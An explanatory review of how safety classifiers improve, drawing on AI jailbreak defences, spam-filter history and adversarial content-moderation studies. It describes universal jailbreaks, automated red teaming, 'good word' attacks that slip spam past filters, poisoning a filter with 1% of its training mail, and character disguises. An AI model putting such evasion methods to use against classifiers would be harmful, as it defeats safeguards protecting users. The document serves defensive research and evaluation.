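# Where gains in AI safety classifiers come from: realistic data, larger models or better design

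## What a safety classifier does and how to tell what improved it

A safety classifier is a model that labels text going into or coming out of an AI system as harmful or harmless. Companies that run chatbots use them to block requests for help with, for example, chemical weapons or computer intrusions. Email providers have long used classifiers against spam, social networks use them on posts, and banks use them on card payments. A developer who wants a better classifier can train it on examples closer to the text it will classify in use, make it larger, or change its design. All three options draw on the same budget. Developers often change several things at once, which can make it hard to tell which change produced the gain.

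AI companies need classifiers because they cannot yet train a model to refuse reliably. Users find jailbreaks, prompting methods that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) treats universal jailbreaks as the main danger because a non-expert would need correct answers at nearly every step of a long scientific procedure and could not spot the wrong ones.

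### Where a classifier sits

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used two classifiers to guard a model. The input classifier reads the user's prompt and can block it before the model answers. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. It produces a score at every token (a word or part of a word), and the system stops the answer as soon as the score passes a limit. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later used a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, because some answers look harmless without the prompt.

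Other classifiers run after the answer has gone out. Anthropic uses more powerful offline classifiers to look for jailbreaks, alongside the real-time guards that block. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude rates each conversation right after responding and assigns it a priority for human review. A late check cannot stop a harmful answer, but a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time and does not interrupt an honest user. Classifiers are only one layer of protection. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* also describes training the model itself and testing it before release.

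### Thresholds and rare harm

Most classifiers give a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system flags the case. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate (also called recall or the true-positive rate), which is the share of harmful cases flagged, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases flagged. Moving the threshold is easy, but it does not make the classifier any better at telling harmful from harmless. Sharma and colleagues favoured robustness in the design and thresholds of an early prototype, which refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a product.

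Even a tiny false-positive rate matters when harm is rare. Take a service with 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful conversations. A classifier with a 90% detection rate flags 90 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the harmless ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 is right. The share of flags that are right is the classifier's precision. With π for the harmful share of traffic, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate:

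precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | about 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

Catching nearly all of the remaining harm barely changes the last column, while cutting false positives tenfold raises it about ninefold. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy, which *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict unethical behaviour, traces to the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. The benchmark assumes that 8% of cases are malicious. At that rate, almost 99% of the flags from the classifier in the table's first row would be correct, so a precision figure means little without the base rate.

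Precision also depends on which harmless cases the testers used. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attack outscores a randomly chosen harmless case about 88% of the time. With attacks at 2% of traffic, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. Precision was 11.7% when the harmless cases were all plainly benign and 3.9% when they were all hard negatives, which are harmless cases that resemble attacks.

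The same arithmetic applies when content moderators use a classifier to estimate how much forbidden material a platform carries. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that when violations are rare, most of the relative error comes from the false-positive rate. On the imaginary service above, counting flags would give an estimate of harm roughly a hundred times the true amount. The paper adds that the false positives in its domain were mostly borderline material and rarely innocent posts, so they were somewhat less wasteful than you would expect from their number alone.

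### Why comparisons need a fixed false-positive rate

Only a comparison at the same false-positive rate can show which of two classifiers is better at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones. Suppose one classifier catches 90% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and a second catches 95% at a rate of 1%. On the same imaginary service, the second would catch 5 more harmful conversations a day and wrongly flag 90,000 more harmless ones. It may not be better at telling them apart, because the first might catch 97% if its threshold were lowered until it also flagged 1% of harmless traffic.

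Sharma and colleagues first set ceilings on false positives, using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. They then looked for the thresholds with the highest detection rate under those ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues tuned two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, so matching refusal rates on a public dataset only roughly equalises how often systems refuse real users.

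Zhang and colleagues report that Claude's self-assessment flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. Their list of harmful conversations came from a stronger classifier, so the 78% doesn't account for harm that both methods missed. A 1% false-positive rate would mean about 100,000 false flags a day on the imaginary service, which is more tolerable if flags are used to rank cases for review than if they are used to block people.

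### The three sources of gain

Deployment-realistic data are training or test examples that resemble the inputs a classifier receives in use. Realistic attacks mainly help the classifier catch more harmful requests, because they include the disguises people actually use. Realistic ordinary traffic contains the odd but innocent things that users write, so it mainly helps the classifier avoid false alarms. It can also raise detection, because when fewer harmless cases get high scores, the operator can lower the threshold and stay within the same false-positive limit. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, separates the two kinds of data. Its attack sets include long prompts, conversations of several turns and known jailbreaks, while its harmless sets include random long traffic and hard negatives.

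Realism also differs from quantity and variety. A million near-copies of one attack add quantity, and translating that attack into forty languages adds variety, even though attackers may never have written in most of those languages. Synthetic data, which a model writes, can easily supply both. Sharma and colleagues had a model write harmful and harmless examples from a list of rules, then had software translate, paraphrase and disguise them. Their ordinary harmless text came from contractors, not Claude's users. Such data can be plentiful and varied but still differ from live traffic. This difference between the examples a classifier was trained on and those it later receives is called distribution shift.

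Adversarial training is a way to improve the attack examples in a classifier's training data. The developer attacks the classifier, or has a model do so, and adds the attacks to the training set. Deliberately attacking a system to find its failures is called red teaming. Sharma and colleagues automated part of it by giving a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asking it to invent new ones. These attacks are realistic to the extent that they resemble what real attackers do.

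Scale here means the size of the classifier model. Many safety classifiers are language models, and some developers publish theirs for others to use as "guard models". A developer can also make a prompted classifier by instructing a large general model to classify, with no special training. A prompted classifier is quick to set up and easy to revise, but running a second large model on every request is expensive. Kramár and colleagues note that it could double the cost of serving the model being monitored if the two are comparably capable.

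Architecture is the classifier's design, including its inputs and how several classifiers work together. An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads the internal signals of the model it guards. The guarded model already computes those signals to answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. But probes can be fragile. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalize to long ones.

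In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more. Passing a case on does not mean refusing it, so many false positives are acceptable at the first stage. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* compares this to referring a customer to a manager. The amount of compute saved depends on the share of traffic that reaches the second stage.

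### What a fair comparison needs

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says a claim that a model has become safer is "only as sound as the eval behind it". To credit a gain to one source, an experimenter has to change that source and hold the others fixed. An ablation removes or alters one part of a system to see what it contributes. Sharma and colleagues used an ablation to test the effect of model size, training classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data with the same settings.

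The test should use held-out attacks, which the developer has kept out of training. The weakest way to hold out attacks is to set aside a random part of the training attacks, because the test then contains attacks very similar to ones the classifier has already seen. Sharma and colleagues instead assembled 5,681 attempts from jailbreak techniques and text transformations missing from the process that generated their training variations. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on attacks by red-teamers whose work had never entered the training data. Kramár and colleagues went further by also choosing thresholds on a different kind of data from the final test. Even so, a stored set of attacks doesn't adapt to the classifier the way a person trying to get past it can.

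Published comparisons often can't isolate what improved a classifier, for practical reasons. A company that retrains its classifier usually starts from its newest base model (the general model that the training then specialises), so the effect of new data is mixed with the effect of a better base model. The classifier's threshold and the model it protects may also change, and a protected model that refuses more by itself makes any classifier look stronger. Developers sometimes pick the best of many designs by their scores on the test set, which inflates the winner's score. In tests with human attackers, the number of holes found also depends on the attackers' pay, their skill and the questions they must extract answers to. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, introduced a cascade together with newer base models, and changed both the bounty scheme and the questions for its red-team test.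 Their comparison still provides some evidence about the whole system, but it cannot isolate the effect of the cascade.

### What theory says about realistic data

There is a mathematical reason to expect realism to help. In Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), *A theory of learning from different domains*, the starting point is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used by somebody else. Write S for the training distribution, T for the distribution in use and h for the classifier. Leaving aside a term for the limited size of the samples, which shrinks as they grow, their result is:

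error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ · distance(S, T) + λ

The first term on the right is the classifier's error on the kind of data it was trained on. The distance compares how often two classifiers disagree on S with how often they disagree on T. It is twice the largest difference between those rates for any pair of classifiers the training method could have produced. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on S and T that a single classifier can achieve. It is large when the two settings call for different labels. For example, if advice on testing a company's network is labeled harmful in the training data but allowed by the policy in use, no classifier can satisfy both.

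The proof uses that best joint classifier, h\*. The error of h in use is at most the error of h\* in use plus the rate at which the two disagree there. This disagreement rate differs from the one on the training distribution by at most half the distance. The disagreement rate on the training distribution is at most the sum of the two classifiers' error rates there. Combining these inequalities and writing λ for the sum of h\*'s two errors gives the bound.

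A developer can roughly estimate the distance between training data and live traffic, without labelling anything, by training a classifier to tell them apart. The easier they are to tell apart, the greater the distance. Ben-David and colleagues tried this on Amazon reviews, using classifiers meant to tell praise from complaint in clothing reviews. Classifiers trained on reviews of more distant product categories made more errors. Their theory also implies that data from other settings stop helping once there are enough labelled examples from the setting where the classifier is used. In an illustration with values close to those of the review task, this happened at about 3,130 labelled examples.

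All this makes it plausible that realistic data improves a classifier, but doesn't prove it. The theorem gives an upper bound on error, and lowering the bound need not lower the error itself. More realistic data might bring the bound down from 0.60 to 0.40 while the actual error stays at 0.05, which is consistent with the theorem. In the review experiments, the distance term alone was well above one half for books and DVDs, which is higher than the error rate of guessing. Ben-David and colleagues say that their plotted bounds are not numerical estimates of the true error.

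The theorem also concerns the share of all cases that the classifier gets wrong, which is an awkward measure when harm is rare. On the imaginary service, a classifier that never flags anything is wrong only once in 100,000 conversations, about a hundred times less often than the one that catches 90% of the harm. One way around this is to apply the bound separately to attacks, where error means missed harm, and to ordinary traffic, where it means false positives. Each then has its own distance, so realistic attacks could close the distance for attacks without changing the one for ordinary traffic.

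The inequality also doesn't show that realistic data matters more than model size or design. A larger model can fit more patterns, which may reduce the training error and λ, but its wider choice of possible classifiers can also increase the distance. A design that reads the prompt along with the answer may reduce λ, because whether an answer is harmful sometimes depends on the prompt. The theorem also treats the distribution in use as fixed, but spammers and jailbreakers change what they send once a classifier starts to block it.

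## Spam filtering: user reports, constant retraining and a new way of reading text

Spam filtering has the longest public record of classifiers facing opponents who adapt to them. Researchers were applying statistical classifiers to junk mail by 1998, and spammers soon learned to write messages that evaded them. Most of the published results date from 2003 to 2023, so they don't show how well today's filters work. But several of these experiments are rare in changing only the labels or only the design.

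### Mail that keeps changing

Tom Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, complained that researchers treated spam filtering as ordinary text classification on a fixed set of messages. A filter on a live mailbox receives a constantly changing stream of messages. In one user's mail, even the daily proportion of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a single month.

This swing matters because the two kinds of error have different costs. A missed spam is a slight annoyance, while a blocked message may be one the user badly needed. Fawcett supposed that blocking a good message costs ten times as much as letting a spam through. Write p for the proportion of spam. If a filter got everything wrong, the fraction of the total cost due to missed spam would be:

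p / (p + 10(1 − p))

This comes to about 4% when 32% of mail is spam, and to 47% when 90% is. A filter that almost never blocks good mail is probably better on the first day, but one that catches more spam may be better on the second. A ranking of filters tested at one proportion of spam may therefore be wrong a week later, even if neither the filters nor the spammers have changed.

The content of spam also changes over time. Fawcett counted words in an archive of spam from 2002. Some, such as "free" and "click", kept coming back, while "Nigeria" and "beneficiary" surged in a single week along with a bank-transfer scam. When filters began to look for words like "viagra", spammers responded by putting punctuation or invisible web code inside them and padding their messages with ordinary English. Fawcett expected developers to shift their effort from trying out learning algorithms to finding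 ways of representing text that could cope with new distortions.

### Same mail, different filters

From 2005 to 2007 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosted the TREC Spam Track, organised by Gordon Cormack of the University of Waterloo. Each filter classified messages one at a time, in chronological order. It gave a verdict and a score for each message, then received the correct label and could update itself before the next one. All the filters got the same messages and labels, so differences in their results mostly reflect design, although some entrants had also trained their filters beforehand.

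*The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) reports that a filter based on data compression performed best in the evaluation's first year. This kind of filter builds one compression model from past spam and another from good mail, then checks which compresses a new message better. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the winning filter missed 1.8% of the spam in the public collection, while the next best filters missed 2.6%. Two popular open-source filters, Bogofilter and POPFile, missed 3.4% and 7.4%, and the worst entry missed nearly all the spam.

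In 2006 OSBF-Lua, an open-source filter, took the lead, though its edge over the next two was small. The strongest filters of 2007 used support vector machines and logistic regression, two standard methods that learn a weight for each feature of a message. NIST's *The Sixteenth Text Retrieval Conference* (2008) notes that these filters used features made of characters. Scores from different years are hard to compare because the mail differed, but the open-source filter SpamProbe gives a rough yardstick. The best filter of 2005 ranked a random spam below a random good message about a third as often as SpamProbe did, and the best filter of 2007 did so about an eleventh as often, a large gain from design alone.

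Part of the gain probably came from using strings of characters instead of words. In *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*, Sculley and Wachman (2007) represented each message by the four-character strings it contained, which had worked significantly better than words in their earlier tests. Writing "viagra" as "v.iagra" creates a new word but leaves the strings "iagr" and "agra" intact.

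### Same filter, different labels

Real users do not correct a filter after every message. In 2006 Cormack also ran each filter with labels that arrived several days late, typically after 500 to 1,000 further messages. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* reports pooled results from four collections of mail. Given one spam and one good message, the winning filter, OSBF-Lua, ranked them in the wrong order 0.03% of the time with immediate labels and 0.19% with late ones, a more than sixfold increase. With late labels it did about as well as the sixteenth of the 32 entries had done with immediate ones, so the delay cancelled the advantage of the best design over a middling one. Advance training offered some protection. Cormack (2007), in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, describes Humboldt University's filters as having "extensive pre-training", and the errors of one of them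 rose by only 16%.

The 2007 contest allowed a cleaner comparison because Sculley and Wachman ran the same filter over the same 75,419 messages and varied only which labels it received. The table shows the number of ranking errors over the whole run.

| Labels given to the filter | Number of labels | Ranking errors per million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| After every message | 75,419 | 103 |
| First 10,000 messages only | 10,000 | 225 |
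| Only mail to certain recipients | 30,388 | 858 |
| 1,000 messages chosen by the filter | 1,000 | 144 |
| First 1,000 messages | 1,000 | 1,105 |
| 1,000 messages picked at random | 1,000 | about 29,500 |

The filter did nearly four times worse with 30,388 labels from certain recipients than with 10,000 labels from everyone's early mail. With the larger set, it made 190 errors per million pairs on mail to the recipients who supplied the labels and about 17,500 on everyone else's mail. This is an unusually pure case of distribution shift, because the design, the server and the months were the same. The gap may be wider than on an ordinary server, since this one hosted many abandoned accounts and some decoy addresses set up to attract spam. Adding everyone else's labels left the error rate about the same for the recipients who had supplied the original ones.

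The other striking result came from requesting labels only for messages whose scores fell close to the filter's threshold, where it was least certain. A thousand labels chosen this way worked better than labels for the first 10,000 messages and almost as well as labels for every message. Random selection looks so bad partly because it provided only one label for every 75 messages, so the filter had very little training when it classified the early mail.

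### Innocent words

The spammers in TREC's collections had sent their mail before the contest, so they could not respond to the filters in it. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested filters against an attacker who could. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes, then the most popular method for filtering spam, and the other used maximum entropy, a form of logistic regression. Both methods give each word a weight, positive if it suggests spam and negative if it suggests good mail, and add up the weights. A spammer can therefore keep the sales pitch unchanged and add words with negative weights until the total falls below the threshold for spam.

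Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so many spammers had used them that they had become a sign of spam. Words that are common in ordinary writing but rare in spam worked much better. With a well-chosen list, adding fewer than 150 of these words got half of the blocked spam past either filter. An attacker who could send test messages and learn which ones got through needed about 30 words at most.

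Testing only on ordinary mail would have favored the filter that was more vulnerable to attack. On ordinary mail, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false-positive rate. But attackers who could test their messages and added up to 100 words cut the spam it blocked by more than 99%, compared with 63% to 87% for naive Bayes. Maximum entropy gave some words very large weights, which helped on ordinary mail but also gave attackers more to exploit.

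Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters with 5,000 extra messages, equal to 1% of the original training set. The spam among them contained the added words, and each message was counted several times so that the older mail would not outweigh the new. The retrained filters blocked as much attacking spam as they had blocked before the attack, to within about 1.4%, and did no worse on unmodified spam. Changing the design of the maximum-entropy filter by forcing it to use smaller weights helped much less. Attackers then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

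The experiment measured recovery only from a known attack. The test messages were new, but their added words came from the same lists as those in the retraining messages, so a spammer with a fresh list might have got through again. Lowd and Meek say they assume, "and hope!", that a filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

Retraining also gives attackers a way to corrupt the filter. Nelson and co-authors showed in 2008 that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make a filter unusable. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam, and it starts blocking legitimate mail. One of the two defences the researchers tested greatly reduced the damage.

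### How RETVec reads disguised words

Retraining deals with a trick after spammers have started using it. Google's RETVec, a text encoder that Gmail's spam filter had adopted by 2023, is meant to handle a family of tricks in advance. It is the strongest evidence in the history of spam filtering that better architecture improves filters.

A language model cannot work on letters directly, so an encoder first turns text into numbers. The usual kind splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and looks up a learned list of numbers for each piece. A disguised word splits into different pieces, and their numbers may have little to do with those of the original, so the filter has to learn each disguise from examples. If each letter of a six-letter word has five look-alikes, the word has 30 spellings with one letter changed and 46,656 in all.

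*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the vocabulary with an encoder that takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes each character's standard computer code as 24 binary digits, or 384 digits per word. Swapping one letter for a look-alike changes at most 24 of them. Inserting a letter is more disruptive because it shifts everything that follows, so a small neural network with about 230,000 parameters compresses the digits into 256 numbers. Training made these numbers similar for altered versions of the same word and dissimilar for different words. The spam filter gets nearly the same numbers for a word and its misspellings, so what it learns about one spelling carries over to the others, and the design can replace many training examples of disguised words.

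But synthetic data also helped. Bursztein and colleagues trained the small network on words from 157 languages, with random insertions, deletions, swaps and substitutions affecting up to a quarter of a word's characters. They also tested the encoder without this network, which shows how much each contributed. On a news-sorting task, automated attacks that altered characters succeeded 71% of the time against a model with a standard encoder. The success rate fell to 46% with the binary encoding alone and 45% with the network added, so most of the resistance to these attacks came from writing characters as binary digits. The trained network helped more with heavy random typing errors, where it raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

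Google's *improving text classification* (2023), a blog post, reports that RETVec improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, cut the false-positive rate by 19.4% and reduced the use of TPUs (Google's own AI chips) by 83%. The paper by Bursztein and colleagues shows that the 38% is the share of previously missed spam that the new encoder caught, at a fixed false-positive rate of 0.8%. The detection rate itself rose by about 0.51 percentage points; a 38% increase would be impossible for any filter that already caught more than about 72% of spam. These numbers imply that the filter went from catching about 98.7% of spam to about 99.2%.

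That is still a large gain, and the test was fair because the researchers replaced only the encoder. Gmail's gain in live use is less clear. Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* reports that missed spam fell by nearly 18%, which does not fit with 38% if both figures describe the same test. They most likely come from different versions or thresholds. Gmail would then be catching between a sixth and two-fifths of the spam it used to miss.

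The 83% saving in TPU use came partly from shrinking the main model, which RETVec allowed Google to do without losing accuracy, and partly from moving some of the work to ordinary processors. The saving in total computation was therefore probably smaller. The filter improved even though its main model got smaller, which is evidence against scale as the source of this gain. Making the encoder's own network more elaborate didn't help either.

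The advantage was much smaller on clean text. Averaged over four ordinary datasets and three types of model, accuracy was 88.0% with RETVec and 85.8% with the standard encoder. A larger model may also learn to read disguised text without special help. In tests on text messages, *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) found that GPT-4 resisted disguised spam well with no special training, and that a smaller model fine-tuned on spam reached 97.4% to 100% accuracy, depending on the disguise. But those models need far more computation per message than RETVec's small network.

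### Spam written by language models

RETVec's advantage depends on spammers distorting their words, and a spammer with a language model has less need to. The model can write a fluent message, reword it for every recipient and work innocent words into natural sentences. In 2005, Lowd and Meek considered detecting their attack by looking for lists of unrelated words, but rejected the idea partly because a language model could turn such a list into sentences.

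*SoK* (2025) reviews phishing messages written by language models and the defences against them, and *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) generates phishing, spam and valid emails to test language models. The time-ordered experiments of the TREC Spam Track ended in 2007, and Google published its RETVec results in 2023, when spam written by language models was new. These earlier results do not show how much retraining or a better encoder would help against such fluent spam. Character-level tricks should matter less, which makes recent examples and signals from outside the text, such as the sender's history, more valuable.

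### Labels from the people who receive the spam

Email providers can keep retraining their filters because users label mail for free. Lowd and Meek's 500,000 labels came from Hotmail's feedback programme, in which volunteers marked messages as spam or legitimate. Each volunteer labelled only a few messages, so the researchers pooled the labels to train one filter for everybody. A service with hundreds of millions of users can collect millions of labels from the same mail its filter has to sort.

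These labels are far from perfect. Users mislabel messages by accident or malice and disagree about what counts as spam. Partly for this reason, Lowd and Meek set their false-positive rate at 10%, which would be intolerable in a real mailbox. Cormack warns that many users never report a filter's mistakes, so the lack of a report is weak evidence that the filter was right. Even careful labelling leaves some errors. Sculley and Wachman traced a sudden dip in their results to one German stock tip, apparently spam, that the official labels listed as good mail.

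AI companies have a harder time getting labels like these. People who get spam are its targets and want it gone, so they have a reason to report it, but someone who jailbreaks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon wanted the answer and will not report it. Harmful conversations are also much rarer than spam. Two-thirds of the messages in TREC's 2007 collection were spam, so a person labelling 1,000 at random would find more than 600 examples. If 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the same person would have to read about 100,000 conversations to find one. Using the classifier to select conversations for labelling would help, but it can only select those it already scores as suspicious, and a new jailbreak may get a low score. Users do complain when a chatbot wrongly refuses them, which could provide free labels for false positives, though a frustrated attacker can send the same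 complaint.

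## Content moderation: examples from live traffic and from people trying to fool the classifier

Email providers get free labels from user reports, but companies that moderate posts and chatbot conversations usually have to pay people to label text, so they have to choose which text to label. Between 2019 and 2025, five research teams tested different ways of choosing. Four of the studies are dated because they used language models that are tiny by current standards. They are still useful because most of them included a test that kept the model fixed and changed only the training examples.

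### Paying people to beat the classifier

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues trained BERT, a language model released in 2018, on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to spot offensive ones. They then asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier would pass as safe. Once they had 1,000, they retrained the classifier and asked the workers to fool both the new version and the old one. Three rounds produced 3,000 adversarial messages.

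For comparison, the team collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. They mixed each set with nine times as many harmless messages from friendly chats and trained the same BERT model on each mixture plus the Wikipedia comments. The sets differed only in how people had come up with the offensive messages. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate and is high only when both are high.

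| Messages added to the Wikipedia comments | F1 on Wikipedia comments | F1 on ordinary offensive messages | F1 on adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 |
| 3,000 ordinary | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| 3,000 adversarial | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scored zero because every adversarial message had already got past it. The other two scores in that column are a fairer comparison, and training on adversarial data scored 26 points higher than training on ordinary data. Adding ordinary data had also stopped helping, as going from 2,000 to 3,000 ordinary messages moved the score on attacks from 41.7 to 41.8. About 18% of the ordinary messages contained profanity, compared with 1% to 3% of the adversarial ones, in which workers relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

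But the adversarially trained classifier also raised more false alarms. On Wikipedia comments, it caught 86% of the offensive ones, up from 82% for the original, but its precision fell from 85% to 71%, so it flagged about two and a half times as many harmless comments. Dinan and colleagues tuned each classifier for its F1 score without holding the false-positive rate constant, so some of the gain against attacks may come from flagging more readily. F1 penalises false alarms, but the harmless messages in the adversarial test were small talk, which is easy to recognise as harmless.

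By the third round, the workers also needed about four times as many attempts to produce a usable adversarial example as in the first. The share of their messages that succeeded fell from 74%, when they had to fool only the original classifier, to 18%, when they had to fool both the original and the latest version.

The workers' average score had dropped from 4.6 points out of 5 to 1.6 over the three rounds, but it rose to 2.9 when the researchers let them reply within a conversation. A reply such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" looks harmless until you know the other person asked whether to hurt themselves. The classifier read one message at a time, so training it on more single messages could not have taught it to catch such replies.

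Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 of these replies and used them to compare designs on the same data. A BERT classifier scored 59.0 when it read only the final reply, 60.5 when it also read the preceding conversation, and 66.4 when the reply was marked off from that conversation. Adding the conversation cut the score of a much simpler classifier, which averages the meanings of words, from 37.1 to 23.6. The conversation therefore helped only a classifier that could relate the reply to it.

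### Four rounds on hate speech

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment on hate speech in *Learning from the Worst* (2020). They used RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, throughout. They trained the first classifier on 468,928 entries from eleven public datasets. Twenty trained annotators then wrote about 10,000 entries in each of four rounds, and the researchers retrained the classifier on the data collected so far before each new round.

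The instructions to annotators changed between rounds. In the first round, annotators improvised. From the second round on, half the entries were small edits of other entries that reversed the correct label, for example by changing the target of an insult from an ethnic group to the local council. In the last two rounds, annotators took inspiration from real hateful content online. The share of entries that the classifier got wrong fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three.

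These error rates are hard to interpret precisely. The annotators were getting better at fooling classifiers, so they may understate the improvement. But annotators wrote the label-reversing edits without seeing the classifier's predictions, which could have made those entries easier and exaggerated the fall in error after the first round.

HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 test cases, gives a steadier measure. It covers 18 kinds of hateful expression and 11 kinds of harmless text that resembles hate, such as denials of a hateful claim. The first classifier got 60% of the cases right and the fourth got 95%. Perspective, a widely used commercial tool for scoring toxic comments, got 77% right and wrongly flagged about half of the harmless cases. The fourth classifier got 93% of the harmless cases right, so its higher detection rate did not come from flagging everything that mentioned a minority.

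After the first round, the second classifier had recognised 91% of the hateful cases but only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than the classifier trained on public data alone. The next round added the label-reversing edits, which probably helped because they showed the classifier pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite labels. HateCheck isn't a fully independent test, though, because in the second round the researchers gave annotators a list of known weaknesses of hate-speech classifiers, and HateCheck tests many of the same ones.

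### Whether attack data ages

One objection to this approach is that people who attack a particular classifier find weaknesses specific to it. Once developers fix those, the next classifier will have different weaknesses, and the old attacks may be of little use. Vidgen and colleagues also trained classifiers on one round at a time and tested them on every round, so their results can be used to check this. Each score below is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries.

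| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Round 1 only | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| Round 3 only | 72.7 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 73.2 |
| Round 4 only | 72.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 69.6 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1 to 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The first round's data supports the objection. A classifier trained on it did extremely well on similar attacks, but worse on the attacks of the last two rounds than one trained on the public datasets. But a classifier trained on the second round's training entries, about 8,000 of them, beat one trained on 469,000 public entries on every test. It also did better on the third and fourth rounds than classifiers trained on those rounds' own training data.

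So some attack data becomes outdated faster than the rest. The first round consisted of improvised attacks on a weak classifier, and nearly two-thirds of them were hateful. The later rounds had a balanced mix and included the edits, which were less tailored to any one classifier because annotators wrote them without classifier feedback. Keeping the old data also helped. On the fourth-round test, the classifier in the last row beat the one trained only on fourth-round entries by more than 6 points, even though it had never trained on those entries.

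Dinan and colleagues found a similar pattern. A classifier trained on their first round of attacks scored only 32 on the third round, while one trained on all three rounds scored 60. One trained on three times as many ordinary messages scored 14. Training on old attacks therefore helped more than training on ordinary messages, but much less than training that also included new attacks.

Neither study tested whether attacks on one type of model help to train another, because each used only one type in its attack rounds. Vidgen and colleagues' rounds also lasted only four months in total, too short for slang and political events to change much.

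A developer can also respond to ageing by adding new examples faster. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves relevant examples and adds them to a language model's prompt when it classifies an advertisement. This lets Google act on a new kind of violation within days. Google says tools based on Gemini, its family of large models, cut incorrect suspensions of advertisers by 80% in 2025. It also reports that, of the 8.3 billion ads it blocked or removed, it stopped over 99% before anyone saw them. The 99% is a share of the ads Google caught, so it is not a detection rate. Neither figure separates the effect of fresh examples from that of a larger model.

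### Choosing which live examples to label

Paid attackers write what they imagine a malicious user would write. Live traffic contains what users really write, but most of it is harmless. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found hateful threats in 0.017% of prompts sampled from OpenAI's traffic. To find enough of them to learn from, the team used active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose the examples that people label next. It worked as follows:

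1. The team drew a large random sample of live traffic, masked personal information and scored every text with the latest classifier.
2. Three selection rules ran side by side. One chose texts at random, to keep part of the selection representative. Another chose at random among texts that scored above a threshold for some type of harm. The third chose texts with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.
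3. The team pooled these texts and reweighted them using other information recorded about each one. The weights grew with the square root of the number of texts, so a group 100 times as large as another would get only 10 times the weight. This made the selection more varied.
4. Annotators labelled the selected texts, the team retrained the classifier, and the process began again.

To test the procedure, Markov and colleagues trained two series of classifiers from the same 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, the current classifier scored 500,000 texts from live traffic and the team picked about 2,000 for labelling, using the selection procedure for one series and picking at random for the other. Everything else was the same for both series, including the number of labels.

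About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. For hateful threats, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%. Over three rounds, active learning yielded about 40 hateful threats, while random selection yielded about 2, too few for a classifier to learn much from. Classifiers trained on the actively selected texts improved more in every category than those trained on random ones, and for rare categories the gain was as much as tenfold on the team's measure of performance. Sculley and Wachman's spam filter had benefited from selection in the same way.

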